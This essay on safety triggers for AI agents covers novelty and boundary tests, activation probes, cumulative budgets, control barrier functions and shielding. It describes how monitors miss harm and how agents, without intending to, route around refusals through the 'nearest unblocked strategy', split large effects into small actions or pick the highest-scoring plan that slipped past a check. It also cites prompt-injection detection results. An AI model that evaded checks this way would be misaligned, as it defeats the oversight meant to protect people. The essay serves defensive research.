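Since stored forecasts are least reliable in unfamiliar situations, an agent could run a deep check whenever an action or state is unlike anything in its past. It can detect unfamiliar actions before taking them by comparing them with a log of earlier ones. Having repeated an action many times without harm is also evidence that the action is safe, at least from harm that shows up quickly.

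The result depends heavily on how the agent describes its actions. Suppose it has logged 1,000 of them, spread evenly over the possible descriptions:

| Yes-or-no features in each description | Possible descriptions | Chance that the next action looks new |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | Almost 0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 38 percent |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 99.9 percent |

An agent that compares actions on only five features may not distinguish dropping a refrigerator from dropping a cushion, but with twenty features, nearly every action looks new and the agent checks nearly all of them. Real actions cluster around a few routines, so fewer would look new in practice, but the designer still has to decide which differences matter.

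A trigger based on novelty also misses harm from familiar actions. The gardening agent may have sprayed its weed killer a hundred times before any reaches the village well, and each spraying that seems harmless makes the next seem safer. The trigger would also miss the danger when an operator who opens a floodgate every spring does so while a school party is camping downstream.

### Does the action reach outside the task?

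Actions that cross a boundary can affect people who haven't agreed to them, which is one reason to expect such actions to go along with harm. For example, dropping a refrigerator out of a window moves it from the flat of an owner who agreed to its removal to a public street, where the people have not agreed. The office agents described earlier also made unauthorised changes about twice as often when their target was linked to other items.

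An agent can often read this signal from the action, for example from the address on an email or the owner of a file. Some coding agents already use boundaries this way. Waghmare and Sufi tested a version that applies across a whole session. Once the agent has read any data, every tool that could send information out needs approval, unless the destination is on an approved list.

They replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. In 29 of them, an attacker had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The boundary test flagged all 29, while a simpler test for actions that write data flagged 18. The boundary test caught the other 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site.

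The extra protection added few false alarms. In the harmless runs, the boundary test asked for approval 1,904 times in 8,761 actions, and the simpler test asked 1,895 times. Both tests still raised false alarms on about 22 percent of actions. Because there were only 29 attacks, the boundary test's true miss rate could be as high as 10 percent.

The test misses harm inside the boundary, such as deleting the hospital's own encryption key. It can also miss effects that cross the boundary only after the action. For example, a dam operator's button, gate and reservoir all belong to the dam, and the water reaches other people's land only after the operator has acted.

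### Reading a model's internal state

The signals so far describe the action or its surroundings, but a trigger could also use signals from inside a language model. As the model reads text, it turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that detects something from those numbers, such as whether the stakes are high. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

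McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using examples written by another model, then tested them on six other datasets. A randomly chosen high-stakes text scored higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one more than 91 percent of the time (a measure called AUROC), compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation.

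At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the researchers' best probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes texts and the best language model caught 55 percent. The probe did substantially better at false-alarm rates of 20 to 40 percent, which are often acceptable for a trigger.

Single words could skew the probe's ratings. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but the rating changed when the researchers removed "emergency". Talk of "responsible money laundering" could make it rate the stakes too low.

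A high-stakes probe estimates something like L, the possible loss, which a trigger needs to test when losses could be enormous. But the probe can only detect stakes that the model represents. If the text doesn't mention the pavement and the model doesn't infer it, the activations may contain nothing for the probe to find.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, showed that a high AUROC does not guarantee a good trigger. Using McKenzie and colleagues' data, Gao combined a probe with a classifier that takes the text as input. The combination had an AUROC of 95.7 percent, but it caught only 64 percent of the high-stakes texts when the threshold was set in advance to keep false alarms under 5 percent. False alarms also accumulate when a probe runs repeatedly. If each check has a 5 percent false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, a harmless task with 10 checks has a 40 percent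 chance of at least one false alarm.

Gao got much worse results when predicting whether a small model acting as an agent would obey instructions that an attacker had hidden in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 92 percent, yet at the 5 percent false-alarm setting it detected none of the 38 cases in which the model obeyed at least once in ten attempts. Other probes had thresholds meant to allow 10 percent false alarms but produced nearly 20 percent, because the test cases differed from the ones used to set the thresholds.

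Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, met the same problem when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These are the shares of attacks that each method missed:

| Method | Short requests | Requests hidden in very long prompts | Requests disguised as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier type of probe | 10% | 88% | 43% |
| Redesigned probe | 9% | 3% | 42% |
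| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 9% | 6% | 21% |

Both probes were trained only on short texts. The earlier type averages over the whole prompt, so a few harmful lines barely change its result when they sit among hundreds of thousands of harmless words. The redesigned probe averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest average. Passing the 8 percent of requests that the probe was least sure about to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed probes of this kind.

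Other recent work suggests that probes will become easier to build and apply to agents. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) cut the training set from 590 examples to 80. High-stakes probes lost only a few hundredths of AUROC, but probes for whether a model had followed its instructions lost up to 0.21. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that probes could detect kinds of tool-use mistakes they hadn't been trained on. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that runs at every token to detect harmful requests and harmful behaviour by the agent.

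### Looking closely before the danger begins

A trigger can be accurate and still go off too late. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) describes a robot on a pavement beside a street. At high speed, the robot has a 10 percent chance of sliding into the road. To save time, its planner uses a simplified model that includes only the most likely result of each action, which leaves out the slide. If the robot slides, it has no plan and must stop in the middle of the road to make one.

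Saisubramanian and Zilberstein argue that it is better to use the full model in states that lead to dangerous ones than in the dangerous states themselves, such as the road. A robot that considers the slide while it is still on the pavement can slow down, or at least have a plan ready. Their paper doesn't test the two options against each other, but the reasoning is convincing, because better planning in the road can't keep the robot out of it.

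Their planner used the full model wherever a sample of short random walks showed at least a 25 percent chance of reaching a dangerous state, and the simplest model everywhere else. They tried it on car charging, racing and sailing problems, counting how often the agent had to replan in a dangerous state:

| Problem | Simplest model | Two outcomes for every action | Full model only before danger |
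|---|---|---|---|
| Car charging, first version | 12.91 | 7.16 | 0 |
| Racetrack, fifth square course | 21.20 | 16.30 | 9.03 |
| Racetrack, fifth ring course | 26.20 | 11.58 | 17.00 |
| Sailing, largest grid, goal in the middle | 52.90 | 11.61 | 0 |

Adding detail selectively beat the simplest model on all 16 problems, and beat adding a little detail everywhere on 13 of them. It also took 21 to 99.7 percent less time than planning with the full model throughout. The method needs someone to describe the dangerous states in advance, and its random walks are also a forecast made beforehand.

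This means a trigger should fire as the agent approaches danger. The removal robot should look at the pavement when it picks up the refrigerator near an open window, while it can still choose the stairs.

### Signals that fail in different places

A second trigger helps most when it catches cases the first one misses. The table below applies simple versions of four tests to invented cases: whether the action moves more than 50 kilograms, whether the agent would be unable to restore what it directly changes, whether the action directly affects anything outside the task, and whether it is a new kind of action for this agent.

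| Action | Heavy | Irreversible | Outside | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a refrigerator from a window | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Email a factory to ship untested brakes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delete a hospital's only encryption key during a routine clear-out | No | Yes | No | No |
| Switch off the neighbours' electricity for an hour, as in earlier repairs | No | No | Yes | No |
| Try an untested setting on the hospital's own drug pump | No | No | No | Yes |
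| Press a floodgate button, as every spring | No | No | No | No |
| Open a bottle of Coke (harmless) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Deliver a shipload of wheat (harmless) | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Only the irreversibility test flags the key, only the boundary test flags the electricity, and only the novelty test flags the pump. An agent that runs a deep check when any test is positive will catch five of the six harmful actions, but it will also check the Coke and the wheat. If it required two positive tests, it would not check the Coke, but it would miss the key, the electricity and the pump.

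Combining monitors that make different mistakes helped in real data. When McKenzie and colleagues added a small language model to their probe, the two together did better than the probe alone, even though the language model was the worse monitor. A high-stakes probe might also flag the floodgate, if the word "floodgate" is enough to make the model represent a flood. Otherwise the designer would need the earlier rule that any control for a large store of energy requires a deep check.

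## Can large effects pass beneath the trigger?

Many of the misses so far came from measuring the wrong thing, such as the weight of an email. A trigger can also fail when nearly all its readings are right. Many actions, each too small to flag, may add up to a large effect. Or an agent may search so many plans that it finds one of the few harmful ones the trigger lets through.

### A million small decisions

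*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* uses the term "autonomic blindness" for a large effect that no single decision produces. In Yudkowsky's example, a million small decisions each clear a 64-kilobyte block of an AI's memory, clearing 64 gigabytes in total without the AI ever deciding to do so. A trigger with a one-gigabyte threshold would flag none of these decisions, even with correct measurements, because each block is about 15,000 times too small. The trigger might not run at all, because an AI that makes thousands of decisions a second can give each one only a very short predictive horizon.

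Yudkowsky thought this was unlikely to cause harm. He was unsure how a large effect would get split up this way, and he expected the problem to be "solved, and oversolved, almost automatically" before any AI could hurt anyone. People hardly have the problem, because they can't do a thousand things at once, and the nearest human equivalent he could think of was an epileptic fit.

In ordinary software, a loop can split a large effect into many small ones. Suppose an office program goes through a mailing list and deletes every address that looks out of date. If the test for "out of date" is faulty, the program may delete 50,000 good addresses one at a time. A trigger that reads the whole plan would catch "delete 50,000 addresses", but this plan doesn't give a number, and nobody knows the total until the program has finished.

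Yudkowsky's preferred solution was an AI that understands itself well enough to be aware of any large action it takes. Until then, he suggested a monitor that randomly samples low-level decisions and checks whether an unexpected number of them do the same thing. Suppose an AI makes 10 million such decisions a minute, and one in 1,000 normally clears some memory. A sample of 1,000 decisions will contain about one clearing. If a fault causes a million clearings in the same minute, the sample will contain about 100, so the monitor can detect the fault by looking at only 0.01 percent of the decisions. Sampling is much worse at detecting harm that takes fewer steps. If only 1,000 of the 10 million decisions were harmful, the sample would have less than a 10 percent chance of including any of them.

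Yudkowsky also suggested sending all real-world actions through a single gate, where the AI would consciously inspect them one by one. At one action a second, a million clearings would take more than 11 days, so people would have time to notice. The gate would also slow all the AI's other work, which he warned might seriously hamper it. Each clearing would still look harmless at the gate unless something kept a running total.

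### A budget for the total

A cumulative budget triggers a deep check when the total effect over a period passes a limit. Suppose an agent deletes an average of 6 gigabytes of old files a day, with a standard deviation of 2 gigabytes. It already runs a deep check on any single deletion above 1 gigabyte, and its designer adds a limit of 12 gigabytes a day. If a fault starts deleting good files in 64-kilobyte pieces, the agent will typically lose about 6 gigabytes of them before the check begins, instead of 64 gigabytes.

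The deep check must cover the whole day's deletions, because the one that takes the total past 12 gigabytes is as small as the others. Each false alarm therefore requires a lot of checking. If the daily totals follow a normal distribution, ordinary work will pass the 12-gigabyte limit about once every two years. A limit of 10 gigabytes would stop the fault after about 4 gigabytes, but it would raise about eight false alarms a year. A limit of 8 gigabytes would raise about 58 a year.

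Someone also has to choose the period. The table below compares a fault that deletes 64 gigabytes in one day with one that deletes an extra gigabyte every day. Each limit is three standard deviations above the ordinary total, and the figures are calculated with the agent's other deletions at their average.

| Period | Limit | Good files lost before the check: sudden fault | Good files lost before the check: slow fault |
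|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 GB | 6 GB | Never reaches the limit |
| 64 days | 432 GB | 48 GB | 48 GB |
| 365 days | 2,305 GB | Never reaches the limit | 115 GB |

A short period stops sudden faults early, and a long one is needed for slow faults. A designer can use several periods at once, but each adds false alarms. A one-day period should cover "the last 24 hours" rather than "today", because a fault that runs across midnight would otherwise get two days' allowance.

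How long an effect lasts is a good guide to the period. The usual limit for paracetamol is 4 grams in 24 hours for an adult, and a day is long enough for the body to remove most of a dose. A weed killer that never breaks down needs a count that never restarts. For effects that fade gradually, the agent can keep a total that fades at the same rate:

new total = r × old total + today's amount

Here r is the share of the effect that remains after a day. If an agent adds 1 unit a day and r is 0.9, the total levels off at 10. If r is 1, the total grows forever, so even a harmless agent will eventually reach any limit, and someone will have to decide whether to raise the limit.

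Paracetamol also shows why someone must decide which actions count together. Many cold remedies contain it, so a patient who counts each product separately can take the full dose of two products and get twice the limit. The count has to include every brand that contains the ingredient, and each patient needs a separate count. An agent's budget will miss combined effects if its designer puts too few actions in each group, and ordinary work will keep using up the budget if the groups are too broad.

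An agent can also add up risks instead of quantities. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, proves a bound for systems that repeatedly decide whether to accept a new version of themselves. If each step has a limit on the chance of a wrong acceptance, given everything that has happened so far, the chance of any wrong acceptance is at most the sum of those limits, even if the steps are not independent. The same reasoning applies to actions. If each of 10,000 unchecked actions has at most a 1 in a million chance of causing harm, the chance that any of them causes harm is at most 1 percent.

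The condition "given everything that has happened so far" is hard to meet. Deleting one of three backups is fairly safe, but deleting the last one isn't. An estimate that ignores earlier deletions will be the same for both, so the bound will not hold.

### Two agents that each make no difference

Stuart Armstrong noticed that adding up impacts can also fail when several agents work on the same job. Suppose two AIs have orders to drain a lake, and each will finish the job if the other fails. Each measures almost no impact compared with doing nothing, because the other would almost certainly drain the lake anyway. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down, each measures its impact as about a thousandth of the real effect. A shared budget wouldn't help, because the two measurements add up to only about two thousandths.

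*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposes making each AI indifferent to what the others do. The forum post *Utility vs Probability* describes how a designer can get this kind of behaviour by making an AI act as if an event were more or less likely than it believes. This avoids giving the AI false beliefs, which is dangerous partly because they may not last. If each AI acts as if the other were switched off, each will conclude that the lake will stay full unless it acts, so the whole lake will count towards its measured impact.

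The same method can hide a large impact, and Armstrong and Levinstein show how to use this on purpose. In their example, a laser could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI, Alice, calculates the laser's x-coordinate, and another, Bob, calculates the y-coordinate. Alice acts as if Bob were off, in which case the laser would miss whatever she did, so she counts giving the right answer as having almost no impact. Bob makes the same assumption about Alice, so both give the right coordinates and the laser hits the asteroid.

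The measured impact therefore depends on what each AI assumes about the other:

| Task | Other AI assumed on | Other AI assumed off | Both acting compared with neither acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain a lake (one AI is enough) | Almost none | Full | Full |
| Deflect an asteroid (needs both AIs) | Full | Almost none | Full |

Only the last comparison works for both tasks, and it requires someone to know which agents belong together. Armstrong and Levinstein call their own fix a patch and warn that patching an idea ends "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe", which may be before the idea is safe.

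Another danger of judging a plan by its effects in an imaginary world is that it may do more harm in the real one. In the comments on *high impact from low impact*, a forum post about the same laser, a reader imagined the AI starting a Ponzi scheme to buy more computers. The AI sells only to people who won't ask for their money before the asteroid hits, so it expects to do little harm. If the laser works, the investors will want their money back, and the scheme will do more harm than the AI expected.

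### Choosing the best plan that passed

An agent usually considers many plans and carries out the one that scores highest, which can make a trigger much less reliable than its miss rate suggests. Suppose an agent has 1,000 plans, of which 10 are harmful. The harmful plans score highest because they take shortcuts and the score leaves out the harm. The trigger has a 5 percent chance of missing each harmful plan, independently of the others, and a perfect deep check rejects every harmful plan the trigger flags. The agent then takes the highest-scoring plan that remains.

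The agent avoids harm only if the trigger flags all ten harmful plans. The chance that it misses at least one is

1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40

so the agent carries out a harmful plan 40 percent of the time. If it chose at random from the remaining plans, the chance would be only about 0.05 percent. Choosing the best plan makes harm about 800 times as likely, even though the trigger works exactly as well as its designer measured and the agent isn't trying to get around it.

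The 40 percent figure depends on the misses being independent. If the ten harmful plans were small variations on one shortcut, the trigger might flag all of them or none, and the chance that a harmful plan gets through would be 5 percent. The figure also depends on the harmful plans scoring highest. If harm had nothing to do with the score, choosing the best plan would be no more dangerous than choosing at random. Real cases probably fall in between, but dangerous shortcuts often save time or money.

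### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." For example, a surprise test of 20 words is a fair measure of how well a child spells, but if the teacher hands out the words the day before, the test mostly measures whether the child has learned those words.

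A trigger's miss rate can become misleading in the same way. The designer may have measured the 5 percent on typical harmful plans, but a search picks the highest-scoring plan that got past the trigger, and harmful plans may be heavily over-represented among the plans with the highest scores.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in mathematics. Language models attempted problems repeatedly while an automatic checker accepted or rejected each solution, and human experts then examined solutions the checker had accepted. The experts rejected 28 percent of them on problems that took two attempts to get an acceptance, 35 percent on problems that took three or four, and 49 percent on problems that took five to eight.

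One reason is that problems needing more attempts tend to be harder. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 5 percent of wrong ones. If a model gets half its answers right, about 5 percent of the accepted answers are wrong. If it gets only 5 percent right, about 49 percent are. A run of rejections suggests that the problem is hard, so the next accepted answer is more likely to be wrong.

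A second opinion from another model may not help much. When two older language models re-examined accepted solutions in the hardest group, they rejected 24.4 and 12.6 percent, while the experts rejected 49 percent.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

An agent that keeps searching after a refusal is likely to try something similar next. Yudkowsky called this the "nearest unblocked strategy", and Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates it with an AI whose goal is to make people happy. The AI plans to give people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, and they penalise every drug on the official list. It then looks for a new drug that isn't on the list. Each time, it moves to the most similar plan that avoids the latest penalty.

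Arbital gives three conditions for this problem: the AI is searching for whatever best serves its goal, there are too many similar options for anyone to list, and the programmers cannot state exactly what they want. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can forbid the centre square and be sure that none of the other eight is equivalent to it, but nobody can do the same for every chemical that affects the brain.

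A commenter objected that sensible designers would never build an AI that maximises a crude goal with a list of exceptions, because the design would be hopeless for many other reasons. The reply was that more sophisticated designs would probably end up searching in the same way. The objection has some force against penalties, but an agent with a trigger can have the problem however sensible its goal is. If a deep check rejects dropping a refrigerator from the front window, the agent's next plan may be to drop it from the side window. This only requires the agent to keep looking for a quick way to get the refrigerator out.

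A search like this could also produce autonomic blindness. If flagging a plan delays it or lowers its score, plans made of many small actions will tend to beat plans with one large action. The agent may then settle on small actions without intending to hide their total effect. This is one answer to Yudkowsky's doubt about how a large effect would get split up.

Arbital suggests that an AI should choose only from the kinds of plans people have approved, instead of from everything they haven't forbidden. An agent with a trigger could be less strict and run a deep check on any plan outside the approved kinds.

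### Making the search less dangerous

A designer can keep the trigger's output out of the search, so that the agent plans without knowing what the trigger would flag, and whether a finished plan is flagged never affects its score. This doesn't reduce the 40 percent chance of harm, which already assumes no such feedback, but it helps to prevent the agent from learning to produce harmful plans that the trigger misses more often. If the trigger missed such plans half the time, the chance of harm with ten of them would be 99.9 percent.

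The same applies to training. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) warn that models trained on feedback from an imperfect checker may learn to exploit its weaknesses. A developer can also cause the problem by hand, by discarding versions of an agent until one raises no alarms. If the developer tests 20 bad versions and each has a 1 percent chance of raising no alarm, Lu's bound allows up to a 20 percent chance of accepting one of them.

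Trying fewer plans also helps. Suppose 1 percent of plans are harmful and always score highest, while the scores of harmless plans follow a normal distribution:

| Plans considered | Chance that the chosen plan is harmful | Expected score of the best harmless plan, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 3.8 |

Going from 100 plans to 1,000 makes harm eight times as likely but improves the best harmless plan only modestly. Stroebl and colleagues had older language models write programs until one passed a set of tests. A correct program earned 1 point, and a faulty one that passed lost up to 8 points, depending on the setting. Even with free computation, the best limit was often below 10 attempts. When a faulty program lost more than a correct one earned, it was sometimes best not to try at all.

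The agent could also pick at random from several plans instead of always taking the top one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that does this with the candidates its checker accepts. If the agent with 1,000 plans picked at random from the top 100 after removing those that failed the deep check, the chance of harm would fall from 40 percent to about 0.6 percent. The chosen plan would usually be worse, with an average score of about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean instead of 3.2.

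The agent should not get a new verdict by resubmitting the same plan. Lu describes a checker that wrongly accepts a bad answer a quarter of the time, at random. If one acceptance in three tries is enough, the bad answer gets through 58 percent of the time. Requiring a majority of the three verdicts reduces this to 16 percent, but only if the errors are independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out that repeated checks of the same candidate are not independent. If the checker always accepts a particular quarter of bad answers and always rejects the rest, a majority vote will still accept that quarter.

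A refusal can also make the agent more careful about its next plans. In the example with 1,000 plans, the agent could start with its highest-scoring plan and, after one refusal, run a deep check on every later plan for that task, whether or not the trigger flags it. With a perfect deep check, the chance of harm falls from 40 to 5 percent, because only the first plan can go ahead without a deep check. The agent needs at most 11 deep checks to reach a harmless plan, compared with 1,000 if it checked them all.

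Deep checks also make mistakes, so the agent needs a limit on how many times its plans can be refused, as some coding agents now have. If the deep check catches only 90 percent of harmful plans, an agent that keeps trying will carry out one of the ten 67 percent of the time, even with the extra checks. This falls to 31 percent if the agent stops and asks a person after three refusals, and to 14.5 percent if it stops after one. With a limit of one refusal, the person has to take over 85.5 percent of the time, but all of those cases began with a harmful plan.

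## Can a local guarantee replace looking ahead?

Triggers and deep checks both try to identify harmful plans before the agent acts. Control engineers, who design the software that steers cars, aircraft and robots, often rely instead on a one-time proof that a simple condition, checked at every step, will keep the machine safe forever. The machine then doesn't need long forecasts or a trigger to decide when to make them.

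### A car that can always stop

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. A car at speed v with braking b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so this one needs 400/10 = 40 metres. Its computer checks ten times a second whether the car would still have room to stop after driving on for another tenth of a second.

The car is 45 metres from the wall. The next two steps would bring it to 43 and then 41 metres, which both leave enough room to stop. A third would bring it to 39, which is too close, so the computer brakes at 41 metres and the car stops a metre from the wall.

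The check covers only a tenth of a second of driving, but the car will never hit the wall, because if it can stop now and every step leaves it able to stop, it can always stop. A car that looked a full second ahead for collisions would do worse. It would detect the wall only from 20 metres away, when it was too late to stop.

Like the stored values in the impact measures described earlier, the formula v²/(2b) is a forecast that somebody made in advance. It gives the car's stopping distance under maximum braking from any speed it can reach.

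### Invariant sets

A set of states is invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. It is control invariant if the right actions can always keep the system inside.

The set of states from which the car can still stop before the wall is control invariant, because a car in the set can stay in it by braking. The set of all states in which the car hasn't hit the wall is not control invariant. If the car is one metre from the wall at 20 metres per second, no action can prevent a collision. The engineer has to find a control invariant set within the acceptable states.

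This is easy for a car with two variables, distance and speed, but much harder for a walking robot. The computation required by the usual general method grows exponentially with the number of variables (Goodall, 2026, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*).

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function describes the safe set with a single number, h, which is zero or more inside the set and negative outside it. For the car, h can be the spare distance:

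h = D − v²/(2b)

where D is the distance to the wall. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem from the 1940s. Nagumo proved that a system stays inside such a set exactly when h never falls at the edge, where h is zero. The modern condition also covers the states inside the edge. In every state x, there must be an action for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

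Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes if the agent takes the action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition allows h to fall quickly when it is large, but only more slowly as it shrinks. At the edge, where h = 0, it cannot fall at all.

The simplest choice is α(h) = h, with time in seconds. If the car brakes at a rate a, its spare distance falls by v(1 − a/b) metres per second. At 20 metres per second, this gives:

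| Spare distance | Fastest it may fall | Least braking required |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 20 m/s | None |
| 10 m | 10 m/s | 2.5 m/s² |
| 5 m | 5 m/s | 3.75 m/s² |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | 5 m/s² |

Ames and colleagues show that any reasonably smooth controller that always satisfies the inequality keeps the system in the safe set. If noise or a modelling error pushes the system slightly outside, satisfying the same inequality drives it back. The computer can also leave most decisions to the agent and change an action only as much as the inequality requires. If the agent wants to brake at 1 m/s² with 10 metres to spare, the computer raises that to 2.5 m/s².

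*Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives a version for systems that act in steps:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × h(current state)

where η is between 0 and 1. If η is 0.1, the car may use up a tenth of its spare distance at each step. Starting with 10 metres, it has at least 9 after one step and 8.1 after two, and the distance never becomes negative.

Someone still has to find h. Ames and colleagues describe one method, which starts from an evasive manoeuvre such as braking or swerving. It sets h to the smallest safety margin the system would ever have if it began the manoeuvre now. For the braking car, that margin is the distance left when it stops, which gives the formula above.

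### Plans that must end somewhere safe

The battery operators described earlier replan repeatedly, a method engineers call model predictive control. This can be dangerous with a short horizon, because a plan may look good up to its last step yet leave the machine about to crash.

The usual remedy is to require every plan to end in a terminal set, an invariant set that a simple, known controller can keep the agent inside. The agent then always has a safe plan, because at the next step it can follow the rest of the old plan and add one step of the known controller at the end. It uses this plan unless it finds a better one.

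For the car, the terminal set could be all states in which it is stopped in front of the wall, and the known controller could keep the brakes on. With a 3-second horizon, every plan must stop the car within 3 seconds, so the car can never exceed 15 metres per second. With a 4-second horizon, the limit would be 20. The shorter horizon makes the car slower but no less safe, whereas an agent without a terminal set becomes more likely to miss a danger as its horizon shrinks.

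### Shielding with a backup policy

An agent that learns by trial and error will propose some dangerous actions. A shield is a program that checks each proposed action and replaces the unsafe ones. According to *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), the original work on shields required them to always be correct about safety and to interfere as little as possible.

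In model predictive shielding, the shield has a backup policy, a simple controller that only has to keep the agent safe. The shield simulates the agent's proposed action, followed by several steps of the backup policy. If the simulation reaches a safe resting state without passing through an unsafe one, the agent may take the proposed action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. The agent starts in a state from which it can recover, and the shield allows only steps to other such states, so by induction the agent stays safe.

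The backup policy can stop the agent from getting anything done. For example, a robot that meets an obstacle may halt, propose the same move again and halt again. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the fixed response with a planner. When the shield rejects an action, the planner searches five steps ahead for the most rewarding route that passes only through recoverable states, and estimates the rewards beyond that. If the search fails, the old backup policy takes over.

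They compared the two versions on 13 simulated tasks. On the eight with moving obstacles, the planner version needed an average of 21 interventions per episode and the original needed 90. (These averages are calculated from the results for each task. The paper's text gives different averages, 24.7 and 124.1.) In one of the hardest tasks, the goal lay inside two thick rotating walls with gaps. The planner version scored 13.0. The original scored −0.9, and most of its runs never got past the first wall. Three other learning methods, which discourage collisions without ruling them out, had negative scores on all eight moving-obstacle tasks.

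Banerjee and colleagues also varied the planner's horizon on a task with rotating walls. Planning one step ahead did much worse than planning five. The agent learned faster with nine steps than with five but eventually did equally well with either, and the computation needed grew roughly exponentially with the horizon. The planner's horizon affects only how well the agent does its task, because the separate check on recoverability keeps the agent safe.

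### Model errors and weak fallbacks

The proof assumes that the model's errors have a known limit. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes manage only 4 m/s² instead of 5. The car needs 50 metres to stop, so if the computer starts braking 40 metres from the wall, the car will hit it at about 9 m/s. An engineer can prevent this by assuming 4 m/s², provided that braking is never worse than that. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a set somewhat larger than the original, so a designer can allow for the difference.

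Banerjee and colleagues needed a perfect model of a world without chance events. Goodall's agent learns its model from experience and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Its shield approves an action only if nearly the whole range of likely outcomes stays safe and ends in the invariant set. By the end of training, the agent was committing no safety violations on any of ten tasks, but it committed some early on, while its model was still inaccurate. That is a serious drawback where even one accident is unacceptable.

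*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that learns how likely each outcome is. If the data put an action's risk between 10 and 30 percent and the limit is 20 percent, a cautious shield blocks the action, which may prevent the agent from collecting the data that would narrow the range. The shield limits risk only over a fixed number of future steps and ignores the risk the agent has already taken. If each of 100 successive stretches of that length carried a 1 percent risk, the total risk would be about 63 percent.

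Some designers learn the safety function h from data. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained neural networks to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would stay on its feet for a set number of time steps. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best overall. Shorter horizons gave too little warning, while 50 steps was harder to learn and made the robot too cautious in unfamiliar conditions. So with only a learned estimate of h, the choice of horizon again matters for safety, and the shield makes falls less common but doesn't rule them out.

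The backup controller also has to work from enough states to be useful. When Goodall tested a simulated hopping robot, the backup controller could recover only from a small set of states, so the shield intervened at every step to keep the robot within it. The robot earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright, but the learned policy never controlled it.

### Harms that the model leaves out

A designer also has to specify which states are unsafe, which is the hardest requirement to meet in an open world. An invariant set has one advantage over a list of forbidden outcomes, because it defines the states the agent may be in and excludes all others. But it can exclude a danger only if some variable in the model reflects that danger.

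The car's model includes only its speed and its distance from the wall. Suppose a lorry is 5 metres behind and can brake at only 4 m/s². When the computer brakes hard, the lorry needs 10 metres more than the car to stop, so it hits the car. The proof is still correct, because the car doesn't hit the wall. Dennett's R1 has the same problem if its model includes the battery and the wagon but not the bomb. Brorholt and colleagues' shield can learn probabilities, but someone must first supply a complete map of which states can follow which, and a map without the bomb would not help R1.

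Limits on model error are also hard to find outside engineering. Tests can set a limit on how badly brakes will perform on a wet road, but nobody can give a similar limit for what people will do after reading an email.

The method still works well for harms that somebody can write down. For example, a designer could require every file to have at least one backup. Before deleting a backup, the agent only has to count the others. This rule holds even after a million small deletions, each of which could be too small to set off a trigger based on size. But the agent could delete the encryption key that makes the backups readable, because that wouldn't change the count.

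### Plans that can be aborted

AI safety researchers call a plan abortable if the agent can stop partway through and undo or contain what it has done, so that little has changed overall. A plan to paint a car using self-copying machines, for instance, would be abortable only if each machine had an off switch that always worked.

The nearest thing to brakes for an agent in an open world is to check, before each step, whether it could still abort afterwards. The removal robot can turn round on the stairs with the refrigerator, but it can't undo dropping the refrigerator from the window. An office agent moving files to a new server can copy them, check the copies and switch the staff over, and it can still go back at any point until it deletes the originals, so the designer can postpone the deletion for a month.

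Aborting also doesn't need as complete a list of dangers, because restoring an earlier state can restore things nobody thought to list. It can't repair harm that people have already suffered, a limit it shares with reversibility as a signal. It also works only if the agent can carry out the recovery, and recent tests suggest that agents often can't.

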